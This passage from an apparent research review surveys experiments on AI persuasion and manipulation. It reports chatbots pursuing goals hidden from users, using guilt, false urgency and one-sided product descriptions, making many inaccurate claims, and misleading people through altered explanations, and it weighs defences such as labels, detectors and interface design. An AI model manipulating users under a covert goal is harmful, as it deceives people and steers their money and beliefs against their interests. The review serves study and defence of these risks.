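Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is large, and GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in the first experiment (from 17.1 to 12.7). With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with such appeals. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger shifts. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people it has already persuaded. Still, instructing a chatbot to concentrate on facts could well make it drop a more persuasive approach. The experiments covered only two issues, so they cannot show how often this happens.

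### The fall in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The choices that increased persuasion, however, generally lowered accuracy:

- The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o.
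- That version's accuracy was also 12.5 points lower than that of the August version.
- The persuasion reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings moved opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

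The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make things up, which did not significantly change its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

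People's own judgment gave them little protection against false claims in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned from both. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

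### Rational persuasion with false evidence

A chatbot that answers objections with facts and reasons is persuading rationally only if its facts are true, or at least trustworthy. Someone can reason well from false claims and still reach a bad conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information to get around a person's informed reasoning as manipulation.

Developers could argue that nobody meant to mislead. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, and these models apparently made mistakes while trying to sound well informed. This defence is much weaker for a developer who has measured the loss of accuracy and releases the more persuasive version anyway than for one who has never checked the model's claims, as the carelessness view of manipulation would suggest.

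The volume of claims is a separate problem, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several reasons why volume works. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both would be compatible with rational persuasion. But people may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut. Opinions formed that way tend to fade faster, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which is mild evidence against the shortcut.

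On balance, a one-sided conversation counts as rational persuasion if its facts are accurate, but not if 30% of its claims are wrong, because its evidence would not withstand scrutiny. Researchers could test how much the false claims contributed to the persuasion by telling participants afterwards which claims were false and asking for their opinion again. If most of the change in opinion disappeared, the false claims had caused much of it.

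### From opinions to actions, and from paid participants to ordinary users

A chatbot that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The information prompt was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). The researchers found no correlation between changes in opinion and signing across strategies or models, though with only 8 and 15 conditions respectively, they could have missed a moderate one. The ranking of development choices in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments may therefore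 not apply to votes, purchases or donations.

All of these trials also paid people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most experiments measure only acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 voters see an advert and it persuades 1% of them, winning 100 votes. If only 2% of those voters would agree to talk to a chatbot, and it persuades 10% of the people who do, it wins 20. With more realistic figures, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but would be much harder to expand. Their chatbots, from early 2025, were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested were clearly more persuasive than the adverts, so the cost per voter has probably fallen, but getting people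 to start a conversation is still difficult.

This difficulty mainly affects outsiders such as campaigns. A company with a popular assistant already has users who ask it questions, including political ones, and keep talking to it without being paid. A change to that assistant's post-training would reach all of them at once. The experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect would be, because most users ask for help instead of listening to a chatbot argue for an assigned position.

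### What a developer can measure and limit

What a developer optimises for after initial training can affect persuasiveness more than model size does. A safety rule that applies only above a training-compute threshold would treat the two versions of GPT-4o alike and would not cover the small Llama. Developers should therefore test persuasiveness and accuracy after every substantial round of post-training, even when the underlying model stays the same.

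The persuasion reward model scored replies only on how much it predicted they would change beliefs, with no added credit for accuracy. A developer who uses a reward model to choose among drafts could first discard those that fail a fact check. That would be slower and would miss some errors, and the system would still choose the most persuasive remaining draft. For an assistant meant to inform people, scoring drafts on accuracy and on how well they cover both sides would be better.

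Making replies shorter and slower is an easier safeguard to apply, and results from the restricted models suggest it can reduce persuasion by about 4 points. People who want a detailed answer would get less detail, so a limit makes most sense for political topics or sales.

Restricting access to data is another way to limit how persuasive chatbots become. Training a persuasion reward model takes modest computing power, but it requires tens of thousands of conversations and a record of how each one changed the person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A shop that logs each customer's chat and whether they then bought something already has equivalent commercial data, and could choose not to train on it.

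## Assistants given a goal hidden from the user

A company that deploys a chat model can give it a goal through the system prompt, without retraining it. If a bank told its assistant to move customers into the bank's own savings account and to keep quiet about this instruction, a customer asking where to keep £5,000 could not easily tell this assistant from an impartial one.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep system prompts private, and most of the instructions in them, such as rules about tone or topics, would not bother anyone. The problem is a prompt that gives the assistant a goal users have not agreed to and would probably reject. Reviewing how the developer trained the model would not reveal such a goal.

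### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants with hidden goals on 233 people. Each person worked through three invented situations, either all financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or all emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that looked like a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and a cheap one with subscription fees that added up. People rated all four options before and after chatting with an assistant for at least ten turns.

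The researchers made three assistants by giving GPT-4o different prompts:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help.
- The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of steering the user to one particular harmful option. Its scoring scheme awarded 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one.
- The third assistant had the same goal and scoring scheme, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

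| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, which would not change the conclusion.)

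The ratings moved in the same direction. The groups rated the options similarly before the chat, but afterwards people who had talked to either manipulative assistant rated the good option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower than the neutral group did, and the hidden target 0.34 to 0.68 higher. When the assistant had the list of tactics, the differences were larger in financial situations and smaller in emotional ones.

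The list probably added so little because GPT-4o had already learned from its training text how people manipulate each other. The assistant without the list still had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses before each reply, and it had the user's scores on a personality test. The trial therefore does not show that a one-line goal would have worked as well. With only about 39 people in each of the six groups, it could also have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the two manipulative assistants.

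Using the tactics made the assistant's hidden goal easier to detect. In financial situations, 28.9% of the people who talked to this assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the assistant with only a goal and none for the neutral one. Even so, more than three-quarters of people found each manipulative assistant helpful. They were choosing on behalf of an imaginary user, so bad advice had no consequences for them, and they may have followed it more readily than they would have with their own money.

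### The Google DeepMind trials

Akbulut and colleagues studied hidden goals on a much larger scale. Their nine studies, published in March 2026, covered three subjects in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. About two-thirds of participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. For half of these people, the system prompt included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it included only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The remaining participants read a set of cards instead of chatting.

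In the policy studies, people gave their view on a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then invest extra bonus money in the same way. In the health studies, people chose between a strong supplement with more side effects and a milder one, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, charities and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

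In the table, people "switched" if they began on the opposite side and crossed over. They "strengthened" their view if they did not begin on the opposite side and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
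| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the assistant was told to use tactics and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. However, the instruction to use tactics made no significant difference to what people in the policy studies believed or did.

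Tactics may still matter in some subjects. In finance, the prompt that asked for them strengthened the views of significantly more people, and in health it did better on both measures of belief. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, where they had validated the judging model, so it is unclear how often Gemini used them in finance or health. The two prompts also differed in more than tactics, because only one of them forbade deception.

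The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to persuade them when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources of information. But a model may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, so this does not prove that guilt backfires.

### Why the health result ran the other way

In health, the assistant with only a hidden goal strengthened the view of 50% of people, compared with 58% for the cards, a statistically significant difference. One reason may be that people found the assistant more repetitive in health and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made the assistant stick closely to the information in its prompt. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they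 looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions.

The cards favored one side, as the assistant did, so every row of the table compares a slanted chat with slanted text. The figures do not measure how far the assistant moved people compared with no persuasion. The effect was largest in finance partly because the cards there strengthened the views of only 17% of readers.

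No group in these studies talked to an honest assistant, so the results cannot separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation. Sabour's trial did include a neutral assistant, but the trial was small and participants made hypothetical decisions. The most useful next experiment would add an honest assistant to the DeepMind design.

### What a release test should measure

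Release tests need to count manipulative tactics and also measure how much a model changes people's minds. Counting tactics alone would make an assistant given only a goal look much safer than one instructed to manipulate, even though the two changed people's minds about equally in policy conversations. Measuring only changed minds would not distinguish good reasons from scare tactics. It would also pass a model that tries to manipulate people and fails, though the same model might succeed with other users or on another subject.

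Tests also need to cover the subjects and countries where people will use the model. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they strengthened their views less often but were more likely to act, for instance by donating or paying for a trial.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) found that more manipulative wording was associated with larger effects in a study of 120 people. However, its index of vulnerability combines compliance with trust and emotional reactions, so alarming wording could raise the index without changing any decisions. The finding is therefore not a good reason to rely on counting tactics.

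Google has used the DeepMind method in its release process. It published early results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The later study added counts of manipulative tactics and detailed results by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues say the method can help govern releases, but they don't give a score at which Google would delay or restrict a model. OpenAI's sycophancy tests also lack a threshold of this kind.

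These counts are rough, because the judging model classified 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of borderline ones. Still, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

### What benchmarks add

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the people with a language model. In *CogManip*, 13 chat models each hold 1,000 short conversations with GPT-4o, which plays users with particular weaknesses who need advice on purchases, life plans or emotional problems. Another version of GPT-4o scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which suggests post-training can limit manipulation in a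 capable model.

In the same benchmark, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 hidden goals such as steering the user toward an option, prolonging the chat or making the user more dependent. Its score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither prompt made much difference to how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. A developer's training may therefore limit how much a deployer can change a model's behavior with a system prompt.

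*CogManip* cannot show whether the manipulation it measures would work on people. Its resistance scores fall as manipulation scores rise (a correlation of −0.89), but a language model plays the user, and the judge assigns both scores from the same transcript. Simulated users may also provoke more manipulation than real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy test on simulated people, Gemini used tactics in 64.5% of replies with instructions and 22.3% without, more than twice the rates with real participants.

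The benchmark may also penalise caution. DeepSeek scored higher for "obfuscation" and "strategic sandbagging" after the researchers told it to respect autonomy, and they think this may just reflect more careful wording. A benchmark like this is good for screening many models cheaply and comparing system prompts, but developers would still have to test the worrying cases on people.

### Assistants that sell

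In practice, the most likely hidden goal is to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book they expected to receive. The shop used a real catalogue, and a random fifth of the products on offer were "sponsored". Some people used ordinary search, and the rest talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

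| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

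If people picked at random, 20% would choose a sponsored book. Replacing search with chat didn't significantly change the share who chose one, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade people. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, mainly because the model used its usual techniques less, but also made it much harder to notice.

The techniques most closely associated with success were ways of presenting the other books unfavorably. The models attached warnings to them or described them in a few flat sentences, while writing at length about the sponsored ones. Outright false claims were rare, so a fact-checker could approve nearly every sentence of a thoroughly one-sided conversation.

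The experiment shows that persuasive models steered people's choices, but it shows little harm. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, about a third of people kept the book, whichever version of the shop they had used. After learning which books the shop had promoted, people who had used a persuasive model were about five percentage points less likely to keep theirs. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were presumably as good as the others, whereas a real sponsor may be paying to promote something worse.

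In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) examined such cases by replicating work by Wu and others. They told 12 models about a travel site's sponsors, then had a user ask for help choosing between a sponsor's flight at $1,200–1,500 and a comparable one at $500–700. The ten open models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. In another test, they prompted the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations.

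These tests had no human participants, so they measure only propensity. When the user tried the simple defence of first asking for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsor's flight fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. This helps people who suspect a hidden sponsor, but most of Salvi's participants suspected nothing, so a travel site could show everyone the table by default.

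### The advertising rules companies have set

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence answers. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads are matched to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18 or place them near topics such as health and politics.

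The software is divided the same way, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One system writes the reply, and another uses a language model to read the chat and pick candidate ads. By October the ad programme covered 89 countries.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares other companies' advertising policies, which differ. Google puts ads above and below its AI-written search summaries and, in some markets, inside them. Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google is also extending ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Google promises to label these ads clearly.

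Most of these rules concern where an ad appears, and placement alone had a small effect in Salvi's experiment. A newer ad format is closer to the persuasive chatbots. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored agents that users can chat with after clicking an ad. The agent's commercial purpose is open, and people who have clicked an ad may be on their guard. Still, Salvi's labelled chatbot got more than half of its users to choose a sponsored book. Businesses that keep whichever version of an agent sells the most would also create an outer loop that can favour manipulation.

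### Forbidding, disclosing or separating

A developer could forbid deployers to set covert goals that work against users, and could train its models to resist such goals. GPT-5.4's steadiness under different prompts suggests that such training may be feasible. The rule would have to cover goals as well as tactics, because Gemini changed people's views on policy about as often when its prompt forbade deception. Deciding which goals to forbid would be difficult. Most customers, for instance, would expect a bank's assistant to describe the bank's own accounts. One workable test is whether the deployer would willingly show the instruction to the user. To enforce the rule, the developer or a regulator would need to see the prompts, so deployers would have to keep them.

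Disclosure is easier to require but seems weak on its own. The share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with Salvi's labels and warning, but the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The labels identified the sponsored books but left the one-sided descriptions in place, and the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Telling people exactly what the seller has instructed the model to do might help more, but Salvi's team did not test this.

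Separating advertising from answers has the best support, because a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally raised the sponsored books' share only to 26.8%. Separation also removes the cause of the one-sided text, since a model with no information about who is paying has no basis for favouring them. The separation has to extend to development, because choosing between versions of the answering model by advertising revenue would create another such loop, which could favour commercial topics or longer chats.

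Outsiders cannot inspect any of this directly, but they could test OpenAI's promise. Free users of ChatGPT can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could therefore ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads and compare how often advertisers' products appear in the answers. The auditor should also track those products before and after their makers start buying ads, in case advertising affects everyone's answers.

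## Explanations, warnings and the order of steps on the screen

Many systems that advise people show a reason beside each recommendation, partly to help people catch the system's mistakes. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that someone who controls the reasons can steer people's decisions without changing the recommendations.

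### Changing the reasons but not the recommendation

Volunteers made one of four kinds of judgement with an AI model's help:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on seven facts such as age and occupation (the model was right 76% of the time)
- whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, based on eight facts (62%)
- whether a passage of text is biased (79%)
- whether a passage of text is toxic (86%)

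An explanation next to each recommendation showed how much each fact or word had counted for or against it. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these contributions.

Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct 65–79% of the time, depending on the task. Next, they searched for the explanation most likely, according to the network, to produce a decision they had chosen in advance. Dezfouli's team had used the same approach in its laboratory games. The search doesn't require access to the model that makes the recommendations.

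To keep the altered explanations plausible, the researchers required the contributions to add up to a total that still supported the recommendation. In an example with invented numbers, the model recommends "above $50,000" for a woman.

| Fact | Genuine contribution | Altered contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Occupation | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Hours worked | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.9 | +0.1 |

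Both totals are positive, so the altered explanation passes. But it makes the case look close, so a reader is more likely to overrule the model.

The researchers tested the altered explanations on new people. The harmful version, which 310 people saw, was meant to make their decisions unfair, for example by getting them to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the four tasks, it made people's mistakes more lopsided between women and men, between black and white defendants, or between left-leaning and right-leaning passages. In the toxicity task, the effect was only marginally significant. The researchers measured two kinds of mistake in each task and found a clear effect on only one kind.

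In the helpful version, shown to 276 people, the target combined people's unaided judgement with the model's recommendation to give a best guess at the right answer. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

People hardly seemed to notice either version, rating the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the model less with the harmful explanations than with LIME's. These ratings are only an indirect test, because the survey did not ask whether anything looked wrong and each person saw only one type of explanation. The study therefore did not measure what share of people noticed.

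An auditor who checked only the recommendations for bias would miss this kind of steering, because the recommendations were the same whichever explanation people saw. An auditor with access to the model could recompute the explanations and compare them with those on the screen. Designers can also prevent the software that writes explanations from using data about how people respond. This would rule out helpful steering too, but helpful steering misinforms people about the model's reasons even when it improves their decisions.

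### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

A language model writes its reasons in free text, which leaves more room for manipulation than a list of numbers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

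A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. For false headlines, false reasons were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

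Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This may partly be because many first ratings were already roughly right, so honest explanations had less to change.

Models newer than GPT-3 can do the same. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found both Claude and DeepSeek v3 effective at deceptive persuasion. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations imitated experts by using citations or statistics in a neutral tone, so teaching people to watch for emotional language would do little against them.

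One remedy is to have the model generate arguments both for and against its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
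|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. People were somewhat less satisfied with the two-sided explanations, rating them helpful 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided ones. But each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. A company with something to sell could also supply weak counterarguments.

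A system can also show people the evidence itself. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with no explanation. The researchers warn that cherry-picked extracts could still mislead.

### Labelling a chatbot's tactics during the conversation

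An interface can also point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Kynnedy Simone Smith and colleagues tested one such interface, DISARM, on a chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had instructions to steer people toward something harmful without revealing its agenda. For example, it pushed people who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Before each reply, it planned which of 17 tactics to use, if any, and which of five hidden incentives the tactic would serve. The tactics included flattery and false scarcity.

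For the first three replies, the chat looks ordinary. A notice then interrupts to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial introduces the tools:

- A small tag under each manipulative reply names the type of pressure, which is emotional, cognitive or social.
- Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may be working on the reader and states the hidden incentive.
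- A summary styled like a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

After the tutorial, people can ignore all of this. The designers tried a permanent side panel but dropped it because people in early interviews found it overwhelming.

The main experiment had 488 American participants. They first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose one of the statements they had rated lowest, sent the chatbot seven to ten messages about it, and rated the statement again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, so a positive number means the participant moved toward the chatbot's goal.

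| | Ordinary chat (250 people) | With DISARM (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, in points out of 100 | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions, out of 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice seemed biased, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM reduced the shift by 78%, a much clearer effect than that of the labels in Salvi's online bookshop. A likely reason is that DISARM showed participants the chatbot's goal and the phrases that served it. The measures also differ, because Salvi's participants chose a book, while Smith's only moved a slider. Some of Smith's participants may have been reluctant to report agreeing with a chatbot they had just seen described as manipulative.

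Few people confronted the chatbot, even with the labels. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged its motives. People argued with its claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives.

Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so a single plain notice might have worked as well as the whole set. The notice would be worth testing alone, because it would take less of people's attention and could appear in any chat window.

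### Judging first, waiting and writing

Some defences need no detector, because they only change the point at which people see the AI's contribution. The best-known example is asking people for their own judgement first. This is not enough by itself, since Danry's participants always gave their own rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and false reasons still swayed them.

The information people use for their first judgement may matter more. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products on a five-point scale after reading Amazon's description. People then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. The table shows how far each summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction, calculated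 from the study's statistical model for people with the same starting rating.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Everyone had already given a rating when the summary appeared, but those who had also read reviews changed their ratings only about half as much. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary. Asking for a judgement first therefore seems most useful when people have independent information to base it on. A shop could easily put the reviews above the summary. Customers would lose some of the time the summary is meant to save, but they might not mind, since participants rated the reviews as more helpful.

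Stronger safeguards make people do some work before they accept an AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so such steps make more sense for a pension transfer than for a restaurant booking.

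Making people wait for a reply could backfire by making a manipulative reply more credible. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people an assistant that started replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the assistant, but those who waited 9 or 20 seconds found its replies more thoughtful and useful than those who waited 2 seconds. Many took the pause as a sign of deliberation, although very long waits annoyed some people. Over ten replies, a 20-second delay would also add three minutes compared with a 2-second delay.

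Tan and colleagues cite other research in which well-framed delays helped people tell good advice from bad. Waiting probably helps only if people use the time to think. The trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of waiting, because its restricted chatbots gave shorter replies as well as slower ones.

Writing assistants suggest words before the writer has finished a thought, rather than asking for a judgement first. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others (2022), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. The assistant favoured one side, and its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. As a safeguard, designers could hold back suggestions until the writer has stated a main point. This would slow writers down, though probably not much on routine emails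 if the delay applied only when people were writing opinions.

### Ignored warnings and general distrust

People tend to stop noticing warnings they see often, so DISARM interrupts only once. However, a single session cannot show whether people would still read its tags after a month.

Evidence on simpler warnings is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Jessica Bo and others in which permanent disclaimers tended to help people rely on AI appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. Palod and colleagues, however, summarise the same work as showing that such measures reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. If they are right, the warnings made people more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

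DISARM's results do not show whether it would cause general distrust. Trust in AI assistants fell during the study both with and without DISARM, and it was last measured after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation. Only the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly further among people who had used DISARM. More importantly, every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting it was always correct. Adding an honest chatbot, with occasional false alarms, would show whether people also start rejecting good advice.

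False alarms could be very common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an assistant's replies are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its warnings would be false, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

A correct warning can also have side effects. Smith and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They also worry that a protective interface may lead people to think it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They recommend giving people an easy way to leave the conversation, such as switching to another assistant. This seems wise, because someone who has to keep resisting the same chatbot may eventually give in.

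### Who runs the detector

A company that runs a detector on its own assistant may lose money when the detector works. A correct warning could lose a shop a sale, and a companion app that profits from messages sent to stop people leaving has little reason to flag them. A shop that chose between detectors by comparing sales would create another outer loop, favouring a detector that rarely flags sales tactics, even if nobody intended to weaken the warnings.

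An outside organisation could run the detector instead, perhaps as a browser extension like those researchers have used to reorder social media feeds. It would have no stake in the sale, but it would see only the text of the conversation, which may not be enough. When two members of Smith's team labelled the tactics and incentives in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task did barely better than chance, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 against their labels.

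DISARM avoided this problem by taking its labels from the chatbot's own plans. A deployed chatbot may produce no such plan, or an unreliable one. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback nearly always described their harmful advice as good for the user. An AI detector that reads a chatbot's justifications could also be misled by them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations mislead AI models that judge answers about images.

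Independence also has drawbacks. Users would have to let another organisation read their private conversations, although software that runs on their own devices would reduce the privacy risk. A firm that sells protection might profit from exaggerating the danger, while a public body or a non-profit would have less reason to do so.

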